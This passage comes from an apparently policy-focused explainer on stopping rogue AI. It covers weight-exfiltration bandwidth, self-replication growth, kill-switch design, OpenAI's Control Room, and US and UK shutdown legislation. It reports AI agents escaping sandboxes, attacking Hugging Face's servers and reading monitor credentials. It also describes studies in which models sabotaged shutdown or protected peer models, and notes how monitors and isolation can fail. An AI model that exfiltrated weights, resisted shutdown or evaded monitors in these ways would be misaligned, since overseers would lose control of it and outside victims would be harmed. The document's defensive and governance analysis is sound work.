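time to leave = size of the weights in bits ÷ speed of the connection

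A terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so transferring it out takes 8 million seconds (about 93 days) at one megabit per second, or 8,000 seconds (a little over two hours) at one gigabit per second. The table also includes the 119 GB Qwen model that Palisade used and a 5-terabyte model. Nolan reports that some frontier models may have more than 5 trillion parameters, which would take up about 5 terabytes at one byte each.

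| Size of weights | 1 megabit per second | 100 megabits per second | 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 119 GB | 11 days | 2.6 hours | 16 minutes |
| 1 terabyte | 93 days | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 5 terabytes | 463 days | 4.6 days | 11 hours |

The cap has to apply to the whole site. If it applied to each connection, an agent with 100 connections could send a terabyte in 22 hours. Compressing each parameter to half its size would halve the transfer time.

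Customer traffic is harder to limit. If 100,000 people are reading replies at once and each receives 200 bytes of text per second, the service needs 160 megabits per second, enough to send out a terabyte in 14 hours. A cap of one megabit per second would shut down the service. The developer could instead put the weights behind a gateway that passes only text, and check that the volume leaving matches the replies customers requested. An agent that hid stolen data in 1% of that traffic would need 58 days to send out a terabyte.

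A bandwidth cap only slows a leak, so its value depends on how quickly someone notices the leak. At OpenAI, almost eight weeks passed between the agents' first unauthorised internet access and the alert that led to the full investigation. In that time, a steady leak of one megabit per second would have carried out nearly 0.6 terabytes, enough for almost five copies of the whole Qwen model. Keeping an eight-week leak below 0.1 terabytes would require a cap of about 0.17 megabits per second.

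A cap on outbound data doesn't stop an agent from using a different model. In some of Palisade's runs, agents downloaded the Qwen weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine, without anyone suggesting it. An escaped frontier agent could likewise pass its instructions and notes to an open model. The open model would probably be less capable than the original, which is a good reason to protect the strongest weights even though weaker ones are freely available.

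### Checking who rents the machines

Computing power for a small model is cheap. Air and colleagues put the price of renting a single A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip that can run Qwen3.6-27B, at $1 to $2 an hour, so an agent would need to earn $24 to $48 a day to keep one copy running.

Cloud companies can make it harder for a model to copy itself by checking who their customers are. Models in the original RepliBench study could rent machines but had trouble with identity checks. The threshold for these checks is hard to set, because a rule that covers only customers who rent thousands of chips would miss a copy running on one A100, and a rule that covers everyone would burden students and small firms. A reasonable compromise would be to check all customers lightly, such as by verifying a payment method, and to check more strictly when a customer behaves suspiciously, such as by opening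 many small accounts elsewhere with the same details.

Identity checks don't stop a model that hijacks machines or has a human accomplice with a real passport. The remedy for hijacked household devices is better security, which Anthropic recommends, according to KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*. Manufacturers could stop selling devices that accept commands without a password, which would also hinder ordinary malware.

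### The red line and a legal ban

In March 2024, at a meeting in Beijing organised by the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), Chinese and Western scientists proposed limits that no AI developer should cross. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* lists autonomous replication or improvement as one of these limits. As quoted in DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’*, it states that no AI system "should be able to" do either without people's explicit approval and help. The scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

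The statement has no legal force, and companies have since relaxed their own rules on replication, as Air and colleagues document. Anthropic originally made autonomous replication a trigger for stronger safeguards in its safety policy, then reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the safeguard thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays a release. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* reports that China's main AI standards body warned in September 2026 about AI improving itself, but the passage does not mention replication.

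The red line's literal wording forbids the ability to self-replicate, and Palisade's results suggest that some public models already have that ability under easy conditions. Enforcing that wording would mean withdrawing models that people use every day for programming, because self-replication uses the same skills as installing software and moving files. A more practical rule would make it an offence for developers, cloud companies or users to let a model copy itself unless an identifiable person has authorised the copies and can stop them.

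A law against models copying themselves would need to allow automatic scaling, where software starts extra copies within limits that a person has set. It would also need to exempt researchers who test replication on isolated machines. Criminals would ignore the ban, but it would bind companies and let regulators act against careless controls before any copy escaped. The law would be most useful if it required developers to prove that they can account for every running copy.

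### How large a rogue population could grow

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR found no decisive barrier to AI agents copying themselves until they could do the work of thousands or even millions of people. Agents that captured 5% of the business email scam market, for example, could make hundreds of millions of dollars a year. METR also thought authorities would struggle to shut down agents spread across many hidden computing clusters.

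At Palisade's prices, $200 million a year would rent between 11,000 and 23,000 A100s around the clock, so thousands of agents are consistent with METR's estimate of income. A million agents with one chip each would cost $9 billion to $18 billion a year. One chip can serve several agents at once, so the cost could be much lower, but with ten agents per chip it would still be around $1 billion to $2 billion. The agents would also have to compete with existing criminals while banks and the police tried to stop them.

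Copying the strongest models is harder still. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, security experts said that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would look suspicious, and one said that a model as powerful as Mythos could not feasibly replicate at present because it needs so much hardware. This is a good argument about frontier models but a much weaker one about small models on household devices.

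Some forecasts of rapid growth have more support than others. In the scenario *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, about 100,000 rogue copies are running by November 2026 and about a million in early 2027. That timeline seems to have been too fast, since Anthropic was still describing small self-copying models as a future possibility in October. Amodei wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked machines), but he gave no calculation for this.

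It is also unclear whether rogue agents would spread faster than well-behaved ones. EleutherAI's *Dynamical Models of AI Governability* leaves the question open, and its central estimate is that neither group has an advantage.

How quickly defenders remove copies may matter more than any of these assumptions. Zhou and Freeman expect a small replicator to double within days. If it doubled every three days and nobody removed any copies, one copy would become a million in about 60 days. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. If defenders removed half of any group of copies within 10 days, the population would reach a million in about 85 days. If they removed half within five days, reaching a million would take about 150 days, and if they did so in under three, the population would shrink. The supply of vulnerable machines also limits growth. Each copy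 of the model that Anthropic tested would need 15 hijacked TV boxes, so a million boxes could host only about 67,000 copies.

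## Building the means to stop a system

Stopping one running system is much easier than finding and stopping its copies, so developers need to build and test override systems before anything escapes. Politicians and journalists usually call these kill switches, which suggests a single lever like the one that stops a factory. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI safety centre at the University of California, Berkeley, as calling this "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality" for AI.

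### The levels at which people can intervene

In November 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *AI Kill Switches*, an explainer by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji. It describes possible switches at many levels, from the hardware that runs a system to the software through which it acts. Each level has at least one "intervention owner", who has the technical control to stop the system and may not be its developer. Each level also allows narrow and broad actions. The owner of a data centre, for example, could disconnect a single chip or the whole building.

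The table applies this scheme to five levels. Most of the speeds are rough estimates, and none of them includes the time it takes to decide to act.

| Level | Narrow and broad actions | Who controls it | Speed | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Suspend one customer, or a whole group of customers | The developer or a cloud company | Minutes | Innocent customers may lose service, and an attacker can open another account |
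| Model | Refuse one job's requests, or withdraw the model | The developer or a company hosting the model | 35 seconds for OpenAI's research jobs, but hours for Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June | Every product built on the model may stop |
| Network | Block one address, or disconnect a data centre | The data centre's operator or an internet provider | Minutes on one company's network, longer across several | Other services lose their connection, possibly including the responders' own tools |
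| Chip | Stop one chip, or let a whole cluster's permission lapse | The data centre's operator, or whoever issues the permission | About a minute, if the chips have the feature | Other customers' work on the same chips stops |
| Power | Switch off one rack, or the building | The data centre's operator | Seconds for staff on site, with a much slower restart | Everything stops, and responders lose any evidence held in memory |

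A broader action isn't always more certain to work. If a utility cuts power to a data centre, batteries and generators take over, so staff on site have to switch those off too. Disconnecting a building from the internet protects the outside world but leaves the agents able to attack other machines inside.

The right level depends on the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues note that a developer could stop a criminal from using a commercial model by restricting access to it, but that stopping an agent that has escaped without its developer's knowledge may require several broader actions at once. They recommend asking where the incident originates, what the least disruptive effective action is, who can carry it out, and how to check that it worked. In July, Hugging Face could answer only some of these questions. It could lock the agents out of its own servers, but it didn't know whose model was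 attacking, so it couldn't ask OpenAI to stop the runs.

There is a separate dispute over who should have the legal power to order a stop. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, calls the current proposals dangerously unclear on this question.

### Throttling, isolation, rollback and shutdown

Throttling limits how much a system can do, for example by reducing the number of agents or how often each can act. It keeps a useful service running while people investigate. But it only slows the harm, sometimes not by much. One agent found the Hugging Face credentials in July and also planted the dataset that made the break-in possible, so running a tenth as many agents might not have prevented it.

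Isolation cuts a system's connections but leaves it running. This protects outsiders and preserves evidence, as long as responders close every route. OpenAI's sandbox was already isolated except for the package store, and that one open route was enough to defeat the isolation.

Rollback returns a model, its permissions or the software around it to an earlier, trusted state, so the developer has to keep a working copy of that state. It can't recall anything that has already left the developer's systems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was supposed to post its results only to the staff's Slack, but also submitted them to a public project on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants, including a rival model, Claude Opus 4.7, had already seen it and used its method. The leak was harmless, but a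 leaked password would have been just as hard to take back.

Full shutdown, the strongest of the four, ends every running copy, but it interrupts everyone who uses the system, and restarting can also cause problems. OpenAI traced one outage to a protective circuit breaker that had paused part of the system for allocating computing power. Other software kept queuing changes based on out-of-date information. When the breaker was released, the queued changes all ran at once and disrupted several models for about 30 minutes. A restart plan should therefore clear any waiting instructions, including notes that agents have left for one another, and bring the system back in stages.

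If an agent may be attacking someone, the best first step is usually to isolate it, because that protects the victim and preserves the evidence. If responders can't confirm within a few minutes that the isolation is complete, they should shut the agent down.

### Keep-alive signals

An ordinary stop command works only if it reaches the system, so anyone who can block the message can prevent the stop. With a keep-alive signal, the chip runs only while it keeps receiving permission, so withholding or blocking the messages stops it. Nitzberg suggests building this into every data-centre chip, with a message from the authorities due every minute.

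Each message would need a cryptographic signature, as a metered licence does, and a time stamp so that nobody could reuse an old message. The authority would stop a cluster by no longer sending it messages.

The danger is that a fault looks the same to the chip as a decision to stop. Suppose a cluster has 100,000 chips, each chip expects a message every minute, and one message in 10,000 gets lost. The chips expect 144 million messages a day, so 14,400 go missing. If a single missing message stops a chip, the cluster suffers 14,400 false stops a day. If a chip stops only after three missing messages in a row, and losses are independent, the rate falls to about one false stop in 19 years:

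144,000,000 × (1/10,000)³ ≈ 0.00014 false stops a day

The price is that a chip can run for up to three minutes after the authority withdraws permission.

Having chips wait for three missing messages before they stop does not help if the sender fails. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Deployment of Telemetry Service Caused 3-Hour Outage* describes a tool that OpenAI installed to make its systems more reliable. Four minutes after installation, the tool had overloaded the software that manages most of the company's large clusters. To keep running through a failure of that length, chips would have to work for three hours without permission, which would be far too long if a model were attacking someone.

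Several independent senders would reduce the problem, because a chip could accept a message from any of them. But the system would then stop only if every sender stopped sending, and a thief who stole one sender's key could keep a forbidden system running. The waiting time should also depend on the use. Three minutes is reasonable for tests of an unreleased model, where a false stop wastes only some research time. A hospital service needs longer, or a simpler backup system that takes over when permission lapses. Otherwise, an attacker could cause chaos by jamming the signal.

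### Separate switches and regular drills

Two stop buttons provide little extra protection if they send the same command through the same network. They are redundant only if no single fault, theft or bad decision can disable both.

| What to separate | Weak arrangement | Stronger arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| People | The team running the job decides whether to stop it | A second team can stop it without the first team's consent |
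| Credentials | Both switches use passwords stored on the company network | The second switch uses keys that staff store offline |
| Networks | Stop commands travel over the network the agents use | The second switch has its own connection |
| Equipment | The monitor runs on the same machine as the agent | The monitor and the second switch have their own machines |

OpenAI's experience supports each row. On-call staff let the run of 27 June continue, and on 19 July agents read credentials for the security monitoring tool. The need for separate equipment is less obvious. OpenAI reports that when commands kept hanging, its long-running model once tried to end every process it had permission to end on its machine. The command timed out, but if it had worked, it could have killed a monitor running there under the same permissions, even though the model was only trying to clear the hanging commands.

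Requiring more people to agree makes a stop more likely to fail. Suppose a company has three people who can order a stop, and each is independently unreachable 10% of the time. If any one of them can act alone, the stop fails only when all three are unreachable, which happens 0.1% of the time. If two have to agree, it fails 2.8% of the time. It makes sense to let any one person pause a system but require two to restart it, since an unnecessary pause usually does less harm than a missed one.

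Drills are needed because a switch can break without anyone noticing. On average, a hidden fault lasts for half the time between tests, so approximately:

chance that the switch is broken when needed = time between tests ÷ (2 × average time between faults)

If a switch develops a fault once every four years, a yearly test leaves about a 12% chance that it will fail in an emergency. A monthly test cuts that to about 1%. The test has to cover the whole chain, from a fake alert at an inconvenient hour to proof that the job has stopped, because pressing the button at a quiet time doesn't show whether the other steps work.

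### OpenAI's pauses and its Control Room

OpenAI tightened its procedures in August, after the Hugging Face attack. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold. According to TechSpot, it also paused research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use the internet, then let some resume under tighter controls. New monitoring tools were to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Fortune (2026) reports that staff then had to pause the job unless they could show within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

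On 20 September an agent in a training sandbox found a gap in the network filters and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026) recounts in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert, roughly two hours later than the August rule would have allowed.

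OpenAI paused training, evaluation and any use of its most capable models with tools. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that work was to resume only after the company had validated its fixes and tested its defences by attacking them. It planned to start a fresh training run rather than resume training the model involved. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* has since set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Frontier training now has no live internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

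In November the company described the system that now carries out its stops. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system connects all the research jobs in which a model produces output, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how a stop works. Monitoring models read the reasoning and actions of the model under observation. If they find a serious problem, they send the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped. An agent needs a new output from its model for every step. The next time the job requests one, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request.

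The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking each one afresh. OpenAI is trying to remove the delay. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the service returns. Engineers call this failing closed, and it works on the same principle as a keep-alive signal. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research, and the company is extending it to other research. OpenAI's public services have a separate procedure for withdrawing a model.

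This is a good design because the stop happens outside the sandbox, where an agent can't easily interfere with it. Refusing new output stops the agent from making further decisions, but any program it has already started on another machine keeps running. Responders would still need to isolate that machine and clean it up.

Even a perfect switch would remove only a small part of the delay:

time to stop = time to notice + time to decide + time for the stop to take effect

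| Case | Time to notice | Time to decide and stop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| July escape, until responders began stopping runs on 19 July | 11.5 days | 5.5 hours | Almost 12 days |
| September incident | 12 minutes | 2.5 hours | About 2 hours 40 minutes |
| August rules at their limits, with Control Room | 30 minutes | 30 minutes and 35 seconds | About an hour |
| September incident, if a monitor had stopped the job through Control Room | 12 minutes | 35 seconds | Under 13 minutes |

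In the third case, eliminating the 35 seconds would shorten the total by about 1%. Letting the monitor act without waiting for a person would save far more time. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, an agent could send out about 1.1 terabytes in two and a half hours but only about 4 gigabytes in 35 seconds. Automatic stops will sometimes interrupt harmless work, but research jobs can usually resume.

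### What a working switch cannot do

Someone has to notice a problem before a system can be stopped, and monitoring is expensive. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so a company under pressure may be tempted to monitor less of its work. Much of this monitoring involves reading the reasoning that models write out, but Fortune notes that research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that this reasoning does not always accurately reflect a model's aims. OpenAI says it designs its training to minimise the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in their written reasoning.

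Long jobs are especially hard to monitor because each step can look acceptable even when the whole sequence is not. OpenAI therefore built a monitor that follows its long-running model's entire session and can pause it. When the company replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. The user can let the model continue if the alarm was false. This is practical, but the user is also the person who most wants the job finished, so a second person should review serious alarms.

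Responders also have to know where the system is running. Large models run in many data centres, set up so that the service continues if one fails. Stan points out that this makes a model harder to stop, and that the developer may not control all the sites. An up-to-date list of every running copy would help, but even a company's own list can have gaps. When OpenAI shut down its research model on 25 July, it overlooked another version from the same family for four days.

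Reaching every copy is harder still. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND told Hall that a local cut-off is technically trivial ("You literally unplug a cable") but a global one is almost impossible. He thinks local action could be enough for the incidents so far. That holds only while responders know where every copy is running. Vermeer has also explored "hunter/killer" AI agents that would track down a rogue system. This idea is much more speculative, and it would create a second set of aggressive agents to control.

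Finally, somebody has to accept the loss of the service. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world and that organisations need a plan for one. Vermeer thinks companies have incentives not to use a switch, even one that is easy to build, because stopping would disrupt their operations and put them at a competitive disadvantage. The cost depends on what is stopped. Pausing 100,000 chips for an hour, at a rental price of $2 each, costs $200,000. If a real incident would cost $100 million, the pause is worthwhile even if only one alarm in 500 is genuine. Withdrawing a model that hospitals and banks use could cost far more and might hurt people, so officials would understandably hesitate.

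To make a shutdown less disruptive, important users can keep a second supplier or a manual procedure and practise switching to it before an emergency. The second supplier shouldn't run the same model, or one shutdown would stop both.

### Whether models resist shutdown

Everything so far assumes that a model does not resist shutdown. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, of Palisade, tested this in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). Models worked through simple problems and learned partway that their computer would shut down before they finished. Several leading models of the time, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown. In the worst case, a model did so in 97% of runs despite instructions not to interfere.

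Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, offered a simpler explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The models were told both to finish the task and to allow the shutdown, and it may have been unclear which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated clearly that the shutdown did, the resistance disappeared in the models they tested. Palisade also found that small changes in wording made a large difference, but its 97% result is hard to explain by ambiguity alone.

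The experiments are weak evidence that models want to survive, since an excessive drive to finish the task would explain most of the results. The motive matters less to the designer of an off switch, because the switch fails whether a model disables it to survive or to finish some arithmetic. The motive does affect the remedy, because clearer instructions can fix a misunderstanding but would do little to stop a model determined to keep running.

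*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), by Potter and colleagues, found that several newer models sometimes interfered with the shutdown of another model, and did so more often when the two had cooperated before. If models also do this in real use, a company should be cautious about letting one AI system decide whether to stop another, as automatic monitors do. The scenarios were artificial, however, and the models may have recognised them as tests.

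Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but OpenAI's long-running model in 2026 often kept looking for a way round. Although this was not a shutdown experiment, a model with that habit may treat a stop as one more obstacle, which is a reason not to rely on older results. Developers should therefore train models to accept shutdown, but also put the switch where the model cannot access it and include a model instructed to resist in their drills.

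## Deciding who may order a shutdown

At present, the company running a model usually has the authority to shut it down. A law that changes this has to settle who may order a shutdown, what evidence they need, which systems the order can cover, how long it lasts, how it can be appealed, and who pays for the disruption. Frazier and co-author Lisa Klaassen think American proposals also leave unclear what a shutdown switch should turn off and when its use is justified.

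### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a company to restrict or shut down a model. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI said that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The table summarises the bill (U.S. Congress, 2026), using the 13 July draft that Lieu's office published.

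| Question | Answer in the bill |
|---|---|
| Who may order a stop? | The secretary of homeland security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence |
| On what evidence? | The secretary "determines" that a covered incident has occurred |
| Over which systems? | Those developed with more than $100 million of computing power, if the company offers them to others and earns at least $500 million a year from them |
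| For how long? | No limit |
| With what appeal? | A request to the secretary within 48 hours, with an answer due five days later, and a petition to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order |
| Who pays? | The company and its customers, because the bill provides no compensation |

The bill lists four kinds of covered incident: a model sabotages a lawful instruction to shut down; it does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage; it hides an ability, intention or action from a monitor or off switch; or there is a loss of control, which the bill defines as the model pursuing a goal that the developer or operator did not intend.

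Only the second kind of incident requires any damage. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* describes a power to act when a deployed model causes catastrophic harm, but under this text DHS could act if a model hid a single action from its monitor. Letting DHS act on such early warning signs is sensible. The power is narrower than its sponsors suggest in another way, because the text requires that an incident has already happened. The announcement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), refers to systems that "can cause catastrophic harm".

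The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". ExploitGym was a structured test, so OpenAI could have argued that DHS had no power over the July attack. DHS could have replied that Hugging Face's servers were never part of the test. This dispute would have taken place while the agents were still running. Congress could prevent such disputes by excluding only tests whose effects stay inside the test environment.

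The same exclusion weakens the link between evaluation and override. An evaluator might watch a model sabotage its own shutdown in a test, but DHS could not issue an emergency order until the model did something similar outside a test. DHS might also learn of an incident too late, because companies would have 15 days to report it.

### Rules left to the cybersecurity agency, and the fines

The bill leaves much of the detail to DHS's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which would have 90 days to write the first rules and would update them every year. CISA could also change which companies and systems the bill covers, and it may need to. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, an interviewee named Bhargava calls the $500 million revenue threshold "very, very high" and expects few companies to reach it. A developer with no revenue would fall below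 it even if it had the world's strongest model.

CISA's rules would have to require companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, suspend particular accounts, cut off all users and shut the model down. CISA would also have to consider the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure and whether to require more gradual measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one ability or returning to an earlier version. Its standards for how to shut a model down would be voluntary, and the bill does not mention drills. A technical defect would not count as a violation if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this would excuse a company whose switch failed in an emergency, as long as it repaired the switch within that time.

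A company that broke the general rules could be fined up to $2 million a day, and one that defied an emergency order up to $20 million a day. The larger fine would ruin the smallest companies covered, which take in $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. But a company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day. If an order stopped all of that income, paying the fine would cost far less than obeying. DHS could ask the attorney general to take the company to court, but setting the fine as a share of revenue would be simpler.

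### Two emergency button bills

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but let the company decide when to use it. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy rejected the committee as a further delay.

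Paul's objection is a good reason to define "advanced" carefully. It has less force against the House bill, whose thresholds would exclude most medical software. Kennedy's bill has a more serious weakness if, as he describes it, the duty applies only to models for sale, because most of the agents in July were instances of a research model that OpenAI never intended to sell.

On 24 September Representative Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, introduced a House bill with the same title as Kennedy's. It would also require developers to install an emergency kill switch, according to the announcement carried by Targeted News Service.

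Paul's objection blocked only the shortcut, so Kennedy's bill could still go through the ordinary process. Lieu said in August that Congress needed to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). All three bills lapse unless they become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### The British refusal

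Members of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, called for a kill switch on powerful AI systems used in the UK as a "vital safety net" (Fadilpašić, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*, 2026). The government rejected the idea within two weeks (Hale, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, 2026). Hale's title expresses the objection that a British switch would give no protection against superintelligences created in the United States.

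The objection is correct about the worst case. An order from London cannot stop agents on American servers, and cutting off British customers would not prevent those agents from attacking British networks. But Britain could use a national power to withdraw a faulty model from British hospitals, or to stop rogue copies in a British data centre. Agents run from Britain can also harm people elsewhere, as AISI's own test showed in July. The power would be worth having for these cases, as long as ministers did not present it as a defence against everything. Most countries without a leading developer are in a similar position.

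### Wrongful shutdown and delay

Someone who can order a shutdown may order one unnecessarily or fail to order one when it is needed, and the damage from either mistake depends on what the system is doing at the time.

| Mistake | Main cost | Who bears it | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a harmless research job | Wasted computing time | The developer | Usually, by resuming the job |
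| Withdrawing a harmless public model | Lost service, perhaps in hospitals and banks | Customers and the developer | Mostly, but not a missed treatment |
| Waiting too long while agents attack from the developer's machines | Stolen data and damaged systems | The victims | Partly |
| Waiting until agents have copied themselves elsewhere | A search for every copy | Potentially anyone online | Perhaps not |

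A simple rule shows how much evidence an order needs. A stop is worthwhile if:

probability that the danger is real × harm prevented > cost of the stop

Suppose, using invented figures, that withdrawing a public model costs $50 million a day and would prevent an attack costing $1 billion. A one-day stop is worthwhile if the danger is at least 5% likely to be real. That threshold rises to 15% for three days, 70% for two weeks, and 90% for 18 days, the length of the June export controls. The standard of evidence should therefore rise as an order continues, but the AI Kill Switch Act sets a single standard for orders of any length.

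The rule is easy to abuse if nobody questions the estimate of harm. If an official claims that the attack would cost $100 billion, the rule allows even the 18-day order at a probability of only 0.9%. A law should therefore require evidence of both the size and the likelihood of the harm.

Delay is most dangerous when agents can spread. The bill's first stage of appeal can take seven days, and in that time a population of copies that doubled every three days would grow about fivefold, so the bill is right to keep an order in force during that appeal. However, the appeal fails automatically if the secretary does not answer in time, so the secretary could uphold a mistaken order by doing nothing.

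An enemy might also try to cause a wrongful shutdown. An opinion article in CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, argues that the AI Kill Switch Act would build a point of failure into technologies the country depends on, including banking, power grids and water systems. This somewhat overstates what the bill would add, because a company that hosts a model can already switch it off. In June, Anthropic disabled two models within hours without such a law. The bill would add the danger of a forged or stolen government order, which companies can reduce by confirming every order through a separate channel. But the article is right that essential services should not depend on a single model, regardless of who can shut it down.

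### Why companies may not stop themselves

Companies are well placed to decide because their engineers know the system, can act without waiting for an official, and are more likely to find a narrow remedy. But a company bears nearly all the commercial losses from a shutdown and only part of the harm from an attack.

Suppose the company in the example would bear a tenth of the $1 billion harm through lawsuits and lost customers. A one-day stop would cost it $50 million and save it at most $100 million, so stopping would be worthwhile for the company only if the attack were at least 50% likely, compared with 5% for society as a whole. A three-day stop would cost the company $150 million, which is more than it would lose from the attack itself. Making companies liable for more of the damage would narrow this gap, but courts usually award damages long after the event.

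Companies do sometimes stop for other reasons. OpenAI paused some of its most important research in August and again in September without an order from a regulator. Both pauses followed serious incidents and mostly affected training and testing. Withdrawing a profitable public model would be harder. Some customers already negotiate kill-switch provisions in their contracts, according to TechTarget, which gives developers a commercial reason to build the switch. But such a contract protects the customer and would do little for a bystander such as Hugging Face.

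In Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, says that no law guarantees companies can shut down a system that escapes human control. All three bills address that problem. Only a bill that lets someone outside the company order a shutdown would help when the company can shut the system down but is unwilling to.

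### How a government could abuse the power

A government with the power to order a shutdown may use it too readily, because officials bear none of the commercial cost of a wrongful shutdown and may gain politically from one. In criticising the June export controls, Rozenshtein argued that the government had enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for using it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

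The AI Kill Switch Act would improve on this by listing the grounds for an order, requiring a proportionate response and giving companies access to a court. It would also require a report to Congress, though without a deadline. But the grounds are so broad that they might not restrain anyone. If even a few of the dozens of incidents that METR has documented across the major companies happened outside tests, DHS could find grounds for an order against almost any leading developer, and could choose its target for political reasons. It would be harder to single out a company if the law allowed orders only in cases of serious harm or a specific danger of it, and made DHS explain why it had not acted in similar cases.

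Consulting two other officials is a weak check, because neither can veto the order and the president can dismiss all three. The bill also leaves export controls in place, so a government that could not meet the bill's conditions might use those controls instead.

Threats to order a shutdown may be a bigger problem than the orders themselves. A company that expects an order might withdraw a feature or drop a lawsuit after a phone call from an official, leaving no order for a court to review. A law could require officials to record any request to restrict a model and send the record to an independent inspector within a few days.

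### Orders that need a second signature and expire

Sharing the decision can reduce both dangers, depending on how the law divides it. If the company and the government must both agree to a stop, the company can block it for as long as it likes. If either can order a stop alone, the company can act at once, and the government can act when the company will not. The second arrangement is better in an emergency, but it needs some way to restrain the government afterwards.

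A judge could provide that restraint. Suppose a DHS official and a judge would each approve one unjustified order in five and reject one justified order in ten. If both must agree, and their mistakes are independent, they approve only 4% of unjustified orders but also block 19% of justified ones. That is too many missed stops when an attack is under way. The law could instead let DHS act alone for a short time and require the judge's signature to continue. One possible timetable is:

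| Length of stop | Who must agree | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 days | The company or DHS alone | A specific and credible warning |
| Up to 14 days | DHS and a judge | The danger is probably real |
| Longer | DHS and a judge, after a full hearing | Clear proof of serious danger, which no narrower measure would prevent |

The second and third rows apply to government orders, since a company can keep its own model switched off for as long as it wants. The judge must be someone the president cannot dismiss, or the president could compromise both signatures. The law should also forbid DHS from issuing another three-day order on the same evidence, so that an official cannot renew a stop indefinitely without going before a judge.

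If shutdown orders expire automatically, a government that misses a deadline could let a harmful system restart. The default should depend on what is at stake. A public service should resume unless DHS obtains an extension. An unreleased model should stay off until the company has shown an outside evaluator that it has fixed the problem, because delaying a research project does the public little harm.

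Compensation would give officials a reason to be careful. If a court found that DHS had no reasonable basis for an order, the government could repay the direct losses of the company and its customers, up to a limit. The money should come from the general public budget. At $50 million a day, a three-day mistake could cost $150 million, and a department that had to pay this from its own budget might be too timid to act. A company whose carelessness caused the emergency should receive nothing, but a customer such as a hospital that had to bring in extra staff during the shutdown should still be able to claim.

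## Reporting incidents

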